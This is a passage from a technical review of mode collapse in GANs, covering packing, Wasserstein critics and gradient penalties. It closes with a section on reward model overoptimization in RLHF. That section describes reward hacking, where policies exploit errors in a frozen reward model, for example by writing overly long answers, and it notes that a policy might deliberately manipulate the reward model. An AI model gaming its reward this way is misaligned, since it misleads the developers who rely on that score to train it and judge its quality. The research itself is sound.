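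The theorems also assume unlimited data, a discriminator that can represent any function, and a loss that amounts to total variation, which nobody trains with because it has no useful gradient. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the same proof gives only loose bounds, so Lin and colleagues give an example instead. One generator misses 40% of the data and another covers all of it unevenly, and both have a divergence of 0.164 on single samples. With packs of three, the divergence rises to about 0.41 for the first generator and 0.37 for the second. The collapsed generator still has the higher divergence, but the difference is far smaller than in the total variation example.

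### What packing achieved

Lin and colleagues took existing GANs, packed their discriminators and left the other settings alone. They also added a minibatch discrimination layer to the same networks. The table gives the average number of modes found:

| Test | No packing | Packs of 2 | Packs of 3 | Packs of 4 | Minibatch discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring (8 modes) | 6.3 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 4.3 |
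| Grid (25 modes) | 17.3 | 23.8 | 24.6 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Stacked MNIST (1,000 modes) | 78.9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 24.5 |
| Stacked MNIST, discriminator half the generator's size | 487.7 | 840.7 | 866.6 | 820.2 | 837.1 |
| Stacked MNIST, discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 78.5 | 484.5 | 601.3 | 667.4 | 264.1 |

The most striking result is in the first stacked-MNIST row, where a standard convolutional GAN (DCGAN) produced 78.9 of the 1,000 digit combinations on average and its packed versions produced all 1,000 in each of ten runs. Reverse KL fell from 4.50 to 0.06, so the samples were also spread almost evenly across the combinations. The generator had two updates for every discriminator update in this experiment, so the discriminator lagged. If the cycling example is a good guide, packing should be especially useful in that setting.

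With small discriminators, packing still helped a great deal but never reached full coverage. The half-size network did slightly worse with packs of four than with packs of three, so a small discriminator may be less able to use a larger input. Packing also covered more modes than ten steps of unrolling had with networks of the same sizes, but the comparison is unequal because Lin and colleagues trained their networks five times as long. Their unpacked baseline had the same extra training, so training time doesn't explain packing's improvement over that baseline.

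A packed discriminator has more weights than an ordinary one, and those extra weights, rather than judging samples together, could explain the improvement. Lin and colleagues checked this on the grid by varying the width of the discriminator's hidden layers from 50 to 250 units. The extra weights made little difference to any of the methods except minibatch discrimination, while packing improved mode coverage across the range. The standard errors were large, and Lin and colleagues call the result preliminary. On stacked MNIST, packs of four raised the number of discriminator weights only from 4.31 million to 4.32 million, which is far too little to account for the increase from 79 modes to 1,000.

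They also repeated the birthday-paradox test on celebrity faces, using batches of 1,024 images and a majority vote of three reviewers. Packs of two reduced the share of batches containing a near-duplicate at every discriminator size. The share fell from 100% to 33% with the smallest discriminator, and from 42%, 86% and 65% to 0%, 0% and 17% with the three larger ones. Without packing, however, the share didn't fall steadily as the discriminator grew, whereas Arora and Zhang found that variety increased steadily with discriminator size. Packing also raised mode coverage in a Wasserstein GAN.

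### Why are two samples enough?

It is puzzling that packs of two can recover 1,000 modes, because a discriminator that relied on repeated modes would have very little evidence to use. If a generator spreads its samples evenly over 79 modes, both samples show the same mode in about 1.3% of packs, compared with 0.1% for real data. Once the generator covers 500 modes, its rate falls to 0.2%, still compared with 0.1% for real data.

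The benchmark's design may explain part of the result. Each picture combines three independent digits, one per colour channel, and two real pictures share the digit in a given channel 10% of the time. If a generator uses only four or five digits per channel, two of its pictures share that digit at least 20% of the time, which makes the collapse much easier to detect. Photographs don't consist of a few independent parts, so success on stacked MNIST may overstate what small packs can do elsewhere.

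Minibatch discrimination gives the discriminator far more evidence. A batch of 64 contains 2,016 pairs. If the generator covered 79 combinations evenly, about 26 of those pairs would match, compared with two in a real batch. Yet minibatch discrimination did worse than the plain GAN in the main stacked-MNIST test. On the ring, it found fewer modes than the plain GAN, only 36.6% of its samples were high quality, and two of its ten runs found no modes. With the same design, however, it did well at finding modes on the grid.

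Lin and colleagues suspect that the minibatch discrimination layer has too many weights. It increased the main discriminator from 4.3 million weights to 48 million. In the "half-size" test, the discriminator with this layer had 2.5 million weights and the one with packs of four had 2,213, so minibatch discrimination's good result there may come partly from its greater capacity. Its poor results elsewhere probably come from the difficulty of training the layer, since a lack of information about variety can't explain them.

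The order of the samples in a pack carries no information, but an ordinary network has to learn this from examples. Lin and colleagues suggest that a network designed to ignore order might work better.

How much packing helps also depends on the setting. In *Comparison of Generative Adversarial Networks Architectures Which Reduce Mode Collapse*, Hong (2019) trained GANs on ordinary MNIST and generated 100 digits in each of ten trials. The average KL divergence from an even spread of digits was 0.581 for a DCGAN and 0.522 with packs of two. Hong could not tell whether the difference was more than chance. The test was small, and the plain GAN already produced all ten digits, though it made far too few twos. The result suggests that packing is better at restoring missing modes than at correcting their proportions, and it doesn't refute the much larger gains on stacked MNIST.

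### Simpler measures of variety

Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) simplified minibatch discrimination in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. Their layer computes the standard deviation of each feature at each image position across the batch, averages these values into a single number, and gives that number to the discriminator as an extra feature map. The layer has no weights to learn or settings to tune.

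Karras and colleagues compared minibatch discrimination with the simpler standard deviation layer on images of faces and bedrooms, measuring how far patches of generated images differed from patches of real ones. On faces, the average distance was 8.07 with neither layer. Minibatch discrimination raised it to 9.84, while the standard deviation layer lowered it to 7.04. On bedrooms, the distance was 6.54 with neither layer, 8.43 with minibatch discrimination and 6.48 with the standard deviation layer. They used batches of only 16 images, which gives minibatch discrimination few samples to compare. They also stopped training early, so the differences may not persist in finished models.

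Standard deviation is a crude measure of variety. Four samples with feature values 0, 0, 4 and 4 have a higher standard deviation than four with values 0, 1, 3 and 4, although the first set contains only two distinct values. The layer can detect bunched samples, but it may miss a generator that alternates between a few very different outputs. Huang and colleagues point out that on stacked MNIST, the layer raised the number of modes found by a small progressive GAN only from 857 to 881.

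Other researchers used the generator's loss, rather than the discriminator, to measure variety. *Distribution Fitting for Combating Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) penalises the generator when the mean and standard deviation of generated data differ from those of real data. In its stacked-MNIST test, this penalty raised the number of modes from 24 to 970.

Gong, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Generated Distributions in GANs to Penalize Mode Collapse*, compare whole distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each pixel and each brightness level, they compute the share of generated images in the batch in which that pixel is darker than that level, and compare it with the share in the real data. The largest gap for each pixel is the test statistic, which they average over the pixels, multiply by 0.1 and add to the generator's loss. The target comes from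 the training data and involves no learned evaluator, so it can't go out of date as a discriminator's scores can.

Gong and colleagues also tested how an ordinary discriminator responds to a lack of variety by giving it batches of 128 real stacked-MNIST images that all showed the same combination of digits. It gave these batches an average score of 0.776, compared with 0.943 for varied real images and 0.069 for generated ones. The high score is reasonable if the task is to judge each image separately, since every image was real, but it confirms that a repetitive generator with realistic images could pass. A discriminator trained with ten-step unrolling scored the same batches at 0.023, yet its generator covered only 742 modes, so rejecting repetitive batches doesn't guarantee full coverage.

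With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov penalty, the number of modes rose from 24 to 1,000. Gong and colleagues then built a harder benchmark from photographs of letters and digits, stacked in threes, with 41,823 combinations in the training data. The baseline found about 18,100 combinations and their method found about 19,700, which is less than half, while reverse KL got slightly worse. Matching each pixel separately ignores how pixels combine into shapes, so a generator could pass the test and still lack most combinations. The penalty also takes longer to compute for larger images, using more than 20% of the training time at 256 × 256 pixels.

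In tests on photographs, adding the penalty to StyleGAN2-ADA, a strong image generator, raised recall from 0.49 to 0.53 on one set of faces, from 0.43 to 0.50 on another, and from 0.42 to 0.54 on bedrooms. Image quality stayed about the same or improved slightly.

A related family of discriminators uses maximum mean discrepancy, a two-sample test that compares how similar samples are within the real and generated sets with how similar they are across the two sets. These discriminators take pairs of images by design. When Lin and colleagues wrote, nobody had established whether this reduces mode collapse.

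### What newer GANs use

The standard deviation layer became the most widely used of these methods through the StyleGAN series of image generators. Huang and colleagues describe it as a patch that restores some of the variety lost to StyleGAN's gradient penalty, which makes training more stable.

Their own model, R3GAN, has no set-level layer. It uses a relativistic loss, which compares the score of each generated image with the score of a real one. Huang and colleagues argue that under the ordinary loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its samples just past a single boundary between real and fake. Comparing each fake with individual real images keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator can't leave out any part of the data. They also penalize the discriminator's slope at both real and generated images, because training diverged when they penalized it only at real ones.

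Huang and colleagues' R3GAN covered every mode of stacked MNIST because of its relativistic loss, since the original GAN loss found only 693 modes with the same penalties and networks. This result counts against the view that collapse comes from scoring samples one at a time. R3GAN's discriminator scores each image separately, and for a fixed discriminator the generator's expected loss is still an average over its samples. The best response is therefore still a single output, or any mix of outputs that tie for the lowest loss, yet the generator covers every mode. Judging several samples together can prevent collapse on this benchmark, but it isn't necessary.

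Judging samples together can also hinder training. Salimans and colleagues said that batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from the whole batch, helps discriminators detect collapse. Huang and colleagues leave it out because the dependence it creates between samples often severely disrupts training. It also conflicts with their penalties, which rely on the discriminator handling each image independently.

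The case for dropping the standard deviation layer from image models is less clear. Huang and colleagues removed it from StyleGAN2 along with nine other features, and FID on faces worsened from 7.5 to 12.5. Their new loss reduced FID only to 11.7, and a modernised network then reduced it to 7.0. The experiment can't separate the layer's effect from that of the other nine features.

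## Wasserstein losses and discriminators that can be trained further

When a generator collapses because the discriminator lags behind it, the obvious remedy is to train the discriminator for longer between generator updates. This extra training tends to ruin the generator's gradient in an ordinary GAN, but improves it with a Wasserstein loss, which changes what the discriminator computes.

### What a near-perfect discriminator does to the gradient

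In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy within 50 updates. It could separate real from generated images even when the GAN had trained for 25 passes and its samples looked remarkably good. After 4,000 discriminator updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by five orders of magnitude in at least one of the three cases.

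They explain this geometrically. A generator that turns 100 noise values into an image of thousands of pixels can reach only a thin sheet within the space of all images. Real photographs probably lie close to another thin sheet. Two such sheets almost never coincide over any area, just as two random curves on paper cross only at isolated points. A perfect discriminator can therefore output 1 on one sheet and 0 on the other, with its output constant around almost every sample. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then log 2, its maximum, however close together the sheets are.

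With the original loss, the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where ε bounds the discriminator's distance from this perfect solution and M bounds how strongly the generator's weights affect its samples. The gradient therefore shrinks toward zero as the discriminator approaches the perfect solution.

The non-saturating loss avoids the vanishing gradient but has other problems. Arjovsky and Bottou show that, when the two distributions overlap and the discriminator is optimal, its gradient is that of

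KL(generator‖data) − 2 · JSD

They regard the minus sign as a fault because it seems to push the two distributions apart. But the expression simplifies to 2 · KL(midpoint‖data), where the midpoint is the average of the two distributions, so it still reaches its minimum of zero only when the distributions match. The more serious problem is that the loss penalizes errors very unequally. It is only 0.033 when the generator drops a mode that holds 10% of the data, but infinite when the generator places 10% of its samples where there are no data. Blaming mode collapse on the choice of divergence is therefore more plausible for this loss than for the original one.

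When the distributions barely overlap, small errors in a near-perfect discriminator can also make the updates erratic. If the errors in its output and in its slope are independent noise, each component of the generator's update follows a Cauchy distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but in their experiments the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the GAN had already converged.

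Adding noise to both real and generated images makes their distributions overlap. The generator then has to train on noisy samples too. Otherwise it optimises its score only at its clean outputs, and the discriminator can ignore errors at exactly those points. Arjovsky and Bottou warn that the generator would then find adversarial examples, which are meaningless images with high scores.

### The cost of moving probability

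The Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another:

W(P, Q) = min E[‖x − y‖]

The minimum is taken over all plans for moving probability from points x in P to points y in Q. Weng (2019), in *From GAN to WGAN*, illustrates this with ten shovelfuls of dirt in four piles, each one step from the next. If the generator's piles hold 3, 2, 1 and 4 shovelfuls and the data's hold 1, 2, 4 and 3, the plan that takes the least work moves two shovelfuls from pile 1 to pile 2, two from pile 2 to pile 3, and one from pile 4 to pile 3. The work is the number of shovelfuls times the steps each one moves, for a total of 5.

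Searching over all plans is impractical for images, but an equivalent formula, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual, needs only a scoring function f:

W = max { E[f(real)] − E[f(generated)] }

The function f must be 1-Lipschitz, which means its scores for two points can't differ by more than the distance between them. For the piles, the scores 0, 1, 2 and 1 satisfy this limit. The data score 13 in total and the generator scores 8. The difference of 5 equals the smallest total of mass times distance moved under any plan.

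*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses a neural network, called the critic, as f. The critic outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability.

The benefit is clearest when all the data are at 0 and the generator produces only the point θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every nonzero θ, whether θ is 10 or 0.001, and 0 at θ = 0, so it doesn't indicate which way to move θ. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which falls steadily as the generator approaches the data. The best critic is a straight line that rises towards 0 with slope 1, which gives the generator a useful gradient at any distance.

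Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for ordinary neural networks, the Wasserstein distance varies continuously with the generator's weights and has a gradient almost everywhere. They conclude that developers can and should train the critic to its optimum. The gradient computed with an optimal critic held fixed is also the correct gradient of the distance, as it was for the original loss by the envelope theorem.

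### The incentive to collapse remains

Under the Wasserstein loss, the generator's score is still an average over its samples, so its best response to a fixed critic is to produce only the highest-scoring output. Arjovsky and colleagues say that mode collapse comes from optimising the generator against a fixed discriminator, and that training the critic to its optimum therefore makes collapse impossible.

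In the piles example, the critic gives pile 3 the highest score, 2 per shovelful. If the generator moves all ten shovelfuls there, it scores 20, compared with the 13 it would get by matching the data. Yet the true Wasserstein distance rises from 5 to 7. A retrained critic would give pile 3 the lowest score, and the generator would have to spread the shovelfuls out again.

The slope limit reduces the harm from an outdated critic. If the generator's distribution moves by a Wasserstein distance d, its true distance from the data and the frozen critic's estimate of that distance each change by at most d. A critic that was optimal before the move can therefore be wrong by at most 2d afterwards. An ordinary discriminator has no such guarantee, because its optimal output can jump from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily short distance.

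A critic trained close to its optimum as the generator changes can also move the generator that is stuck in the Coulomb GAN example. Suppose half the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and half between 10 and 11, while the generator covers only the first interval. An optimal ordinary discriminator is flat on the first interval, so the generated samples don't move. The optimal Wasserstein critic rises with slope 1 from 0 to 11, so every generated sample starts moving right.

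If the critic stayed frozen, all the samples would end up at the far right. If it is instead retrained once they have moved by 0.1, its score decreases from position 0 to 0.2 and increases beyond 0.2, so the leftmost tenth of the samples turn back while the others keep moving right. With further retraining, the samples split between the two intervals, provided that the generator can move them independently.

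A generator that has collapsed to a single point can't split in this way. If half the data are at 0 and half are at 10, the Wasserstein distance is 5 wherever that point lies between them. So even with a perfect critic, moving the point within that range doesn't reduce the loss, and identical samples can't separate because they all receive the same gradient.

The Wasserstein distance also does not penalise missing data especially heavily. The penalty for a missing mode is the mode's probability multiplied by how far that probability has to move. The earlier generators Q1, which misses the lowest fifth of the data, and Q2, which covers everything unevenly, both have a Wasserstein distance of exactly 0.1 from the data, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence was more than three times as large for Q1 as for Q2.

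### Clipping and gradient penalties

The original algorithm enforces the slope limit by clipping the critic's weights:

1. Draw 64 real and 64 generated samples, and update the critic to increase the difference between their average scores.
2. Clip every critic weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01.
3. Repeat until the critic has had five updates.
4. Update the generator once to raise the average score of its samples.

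Clipping guarantees only that the critic's slope stays below some constant K, so the critic estimates a multiple of the Wasserstein distance. Five updates also fall far short of training the critic to its optimum. Arjovsky and colleagues call clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". The weights take a long time to reach their limits if the clipping range is wide, and the gradients can vanish in a deep critic if it is narrow.

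In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found both problems in practice. In a 12-layer critic, gradients either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at all three clipping ranges they tried. Clipping also pushed many weights to the ends of the allowed range. On simple datasets, clipped critics learned overly simple functions that missed much of the data's structure, even when trained to their optimum.

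Their replacement, WGAN-GP, adds a gradient penalty to the critic's loss:

10 · E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

Each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real and a generated sample. The target slope is 1 because an optimal critic has that slope along the lines that join each generated point to the real point it is matched with in the optimal pairing. The optimal pairing isn't known in advance, so the penalty uses randomly paired samples. It therefore encourages the slope limit without guaranteeing it.

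The penalty made training much more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs on small photographs, with the standard GAN loss and again with WGAN-GP. If success means an inception score above 5, WGAN-GP succeeded with 189 designs and the standard GAN with 42, all of which were among the 189. They say they chose the range of designs to show where their method works. When both methods could train equivalent designs, image quality was about the same.

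It is less clear that the Wasserstein distance itself explains these gains. *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that standard methods fail to enforce the slope limit. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) finds that the losses in common use do not approximate the distance between the full distributions, and that approximating the distance between small batches more closely makes the samples worse. It also criticises the distance as a loss for images because the distance compares them pixel by pixel. But Kwon and colleagues estimated the distance accurately with their own method and still obtained competitive images, so accuracy isn't always harmful. Wasserstein GANs more plausibly succeed because they control the critic's slope and train the critic more often.

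### How much collapse Wasserstein GANs prevent

Arjovsky and colleagues saw no evidence of mode collapse in any of their Wasserstein GAN experiments. They tested three generator designs on photographs of bedrooms, including a simple four-layer network that collapsed badly with the standard GAN loss. But they judged variety only by eye, which can easily overlook missing modes.

Stacked MNIST gives a less favourable result. Lin and colleagues trained a small WGAN-GP, whose layers had a quarter of the feature maps in their main experiment, and then packed its critic:

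| Critic | Modes found | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Single samples | 314.3 | 2.44 |
| Packs of 2 | 927.6 | 0.59 |
| Packs of 3 | 948.7 | 0.50 |
| Packs of 4 | 965.7 | 0.42 |

A reverse KL of 2.44 corresponds to an even spread over only about 87 modes, so a Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty is not enough to prevent mode collapse. However, the experiment may not be a fair test of the full method. Lin and colleagues say that they followed the settings of their main experiment, which updated the generator twice for every discriminator update. The original Wasserstein algorithm instead updates the critic five times for every generator update. If they kept the two-to-one schedule, they tested the loss without the extra critic training that was supposed to prevent collapse.

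The total variation theorems also don't explain packing's success here. If the distance between two packs is the sum of the distances between their members, the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of packs of m samples is exactly m times the distance between the distributions of single samples. Packing then can't change which generator minimizes the loss under an ideal critic. The large gain suggests that the critic was far from ideal, perhaps because it lagged behind the generator, and that receiving several samples together compensated for this.

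A comparison by Huang and colleagues lists WGAN-GP at 959 modes, with a reverse KL of 0.73. That is far better than 314, but the networks differ, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from network size and how much from the training schedule.

### Why Wasserstein GANs can keep circling

Training can drift away from the solution even after the generator has covered the modes. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studied this with the Dirac GAN, whose generator produces a single point θ. The discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ, so it isn't subject to forgetting and has enough capacity to represent the best score.

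With a Wasserstein loss, this is the xy game with a limit on ψ. When θ crosses 0, the optimal slope jumps from one end of its range to the other. A critic with a fixed number of updates changes its slope gradually, so it keeps pushing the generator past the data. Mescheder and colleagues prove that such a Wasserstein GAN generally doesn't converge at a fixed learning rate, and find that WGAN-GP doesn't converge in this game either. Its penalty pulls the slope towards 1, but the generator can stay at the solution only if the critic is flat there.

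They acknowledge that a critic kept exactly optimal might ensure convergence. In this game, such a critic would at least keep the error small. A generator that starts at 0.25 and takes steps of 0.1 would move to 0.15, then to 0.05, and then alternate between −0.05 and 0.05.

The alternative is to penalise any slope at all. Mescheder and colleagues propose two versions, R1 at real samples and R2 at generated ones:

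R1 = (γ/2) · E[‖∇D(real)‖²]

R2 = (γ/2) · E[‖∇D(generated)‖²]

In the xy game, either penalty acts like friction on the discriminator. With simultaneous updates, a step size of 0.1 and γ = 1, the players spiral inwards because each update multiplies the squared radius by 0.91 on average, compared with 1.01 without the penalty.

Mescheder and colleagues prove that GANs with either penalty converge if they start close enough to a solution and take small enough steps, under some further conditions. The Dirac GAN has only one mode, and the theorem doesn't cover a generator that has already collapsed. Their image experiments give more direct evidence about collapse. On ImageNet photographs from all 1,000 classes and on high-resolution faces, training without regularisation quickly led to mode collapse, while training with R1 was stable.

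Penalising the discriminator's slope could also help a generator find data it is missing. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) argues that an ordinary discriminator concentrates on regions where real and generated samples are close together, leaving almost no gradient elsewhere. A penalty that pulls the slope towards zero encourages more even slopes across the data rather than steepness concentrated in one place. The penalty's strength matters, since Thanh-Tung and Tran still saw mild collapse with a weak penalty of this kind.

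### R3GAN: paired scores and two penalties

Huang and colleagues combine R1 and R2 with a loss from *The relativistic discriminator* (2018). With higher scores for more realistic images, the loss is

E[f(D(x) − D(G(z)))], with f(t) = −log(1 + exp(−t))

The discriminator tries to raise the average of f(t), where t is a real image's score minus the score of the generated image paired with it, and the generator tries to lower that average. If f(t) were t, this would be the Wasserstein loss, because the average difference between paired scores equals the difference between the average scores. Pairing matters only because f is curved. Once a real image scores far above the generated image paired with it, widening the gap gains the discriminator almost nothing.

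The case for pairing rests on *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020), which proves that a class of losses with separate terms for real and generated samples, including the original GAN loss, has exponentially many bad basins. These basins look like mode collapse, and a generator can't escape one unless the loss rises along the way. The paired loss has no such basins. But Huang and colleagues point out that gradient descent won't necessarily find a path to the solution just because one exists, and they prove that training with the paired loss alone doesn't always converge.

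When Huang and colleagues trained small networks on stacked MNIST with R1 alone, the discriminator's gradient exploded at generated samples under both the ordinary and the paired loss. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 didn't help with the paired loss. This is a practical limit of the convergence theorems, under which R1 should be enough near a solution. With both penalties, training was stable under either loss, but the ordinary loss still missed about 300 modes.

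The full R3GAN, with its modernised network, covers all 1,000 modes more evenly than the small test network did, with a reverse KL of 0.029. On photographs, where nobody can count the modes, the gains in variety are smaller. Its recall is 0.49 on 256 × 256 faces, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2. On 64 × 64 ImageNet, its recall is 0.59, slightly below the figure of about 0.63 for many diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

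*Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses the same combination of paired loss, R1 and R2 for its GAN baseline, with penalties that weaken during training. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested whether R3GAN scales to higher-resolution ImageNet images or to large text-to-image models.

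## Overoptimization against a frozen reward model

Most remedies for mode collapse rely on a discriminator that keeps learning. Developers of language models often train the evaluator first and then leave it fixed while another model trains against it. If that model learns to exploit an error in the frozen evaluator, the error stays uncorrected. Metz and colleagues suspected that this was why saved copies of old discriminators made their GAN less stable.

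### From human preferences to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness. It starts with preference pairs, in which people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a question about who is president of South Africa. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The preferred reply named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that recent sources are worth checking. That reply is more up to date but also much longer, and the pair alone can't show which of these differences is why it was preferred.

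The reward model learns from many such pairs. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model, replacing the output layer with one that gives a single number, r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that people choose A is 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which is −log of the probability assigned to the choice people made. With a one-point lead for A, the loss is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

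The reward model then stays fixed, and the policy, which is the language model in training, writes responses for it to score. Text consists of discrete words, so the policy can't follow the gradient of the score as a GAN generator does. Reinforcement learning instead makes sampled responses more likely if they scored well and less likely if they scored badly. The policy π maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π‖π_ref)

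where x is a prompt, y is a response, and π_ref is a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The second term is the KL penalty, and τ sets its strength.

Without the penalty, the argument about a fixed discriminator applies unchanged, and the policy does best by always giving the highest-scoring response to each prompt. With the penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

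π_ref(y) · exp(r(x, y)/τ)

When one response scores two points more than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 7.4 at τ = 1 and by about 485 million at τ = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore lets the model put nearly all its probability on the top-scoring responses.

### Measuring overoptimization

Overoptimization means training against an imperfect score past the point where true quality starts to fall, even though the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply the term to static learned models, such as reward models and discriminators. They regard overoptimization of reward models as a special case of reward hacking, which also covers handwritten scores.

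Suppose a programmer scores summaries by counting keywords, and the policy learns to output a bare list of keywords. The programmer can read the scoring rule and rewrite it. A reward model has no written rule to correct. It is an estimate from a limited set of comparisons, usually good for responses like those in the set and unreliable for others. Early training against it therefore tends to improve quality, but optimizing too far reduces it.

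Tracking true quality throughout training would take more human judgements than researchers can afford, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded the gold model's score throughout.

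They did this with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the initial and optimised policies. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed these laws:

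Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. The table uses α = 1 for both methods, with β = 0.2 for best-of-n and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, as illustrative values:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
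| Formula for d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 20.1 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 25 | 148 |

Best-of-n would reach this peak at about 1,400 responses per prompt. Halving the β for best-of-n would double both the distance to the peak and the score at the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. β fell smoothly as proxies grew larger, so larger proxies withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained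 less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It only limited how far the policy moved, much like ending training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

The gold model also limits what the experiment can establish, because the design leaves out the gap between people's labels and their real intent. For example, people sometimes prefer a response that merely looks right. Gao and colleagues warn that the laws may fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

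### Why optimisation finds the errors

Even random errors inflate the highest score. Suppose 100 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring response is then overrated by 2.5 points on average, or by 3.2 points if there are 1,000 responses.

This kind of selection wastes effort but does no harm. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the error has a third of the variance of quality, each four-point gain in proxy score brings a three-point gain in real quality. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues link this effect to α.

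Gao and colleagues expect that the decline, and so most of β, comes from a change in the policy's responses, which become less like the reward model's training data as the policy trains. If longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers even when the extra text no longer helps. In similar experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

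High average accuracy gives little protection against this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model with unlimited data whose average error is very low because it is wrong only in a small region of inputs. An optimiser that searches for the highest prediction selects inputs from that region, and the predicted improvement can be arbitrarily far from the true one.

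But a reward error does damage only if it changes what the policy learns. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies errors by which outputs gain probability during training, and proves that some have a negligible effect and others even help increase true quality. For instance, training can't reinforce an overrated response that the policy never samples. The number of mistakes a reward model makes on a fixed test set is therefore a poor predictor of how it will perform in training.

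The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a million responses, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. If the policy writes it once in a hundred responses, the average score rises by about 10 points and the KL divergence by only about 0.08, while the policy's real quality hardly changes.

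If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, a one-in-a-million error is less than five points. The same shift then adds about 0.05 points, which is less than the penalty for that shift at τ = 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the best policy under a KL penalty improves true quality.

### What later experiments changed

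The reinforcement learning law also describes methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the law fitted DPO and related methods with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length during training didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length is evidently not the only feature that policies exploit.

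Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for the best achievable gain. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, it grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

They model responses as random draws whose quality is normally distributed. The best of m such draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations, and M comparisons can rank only a limited number of responses. A KL budget much larger than log M therefore can't produce further improvement, and using it all risks overoptimization. By this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify increasing the KL budget by 2.3, which corresponds to drawing about ten times as many responses in best-of-n sampling.

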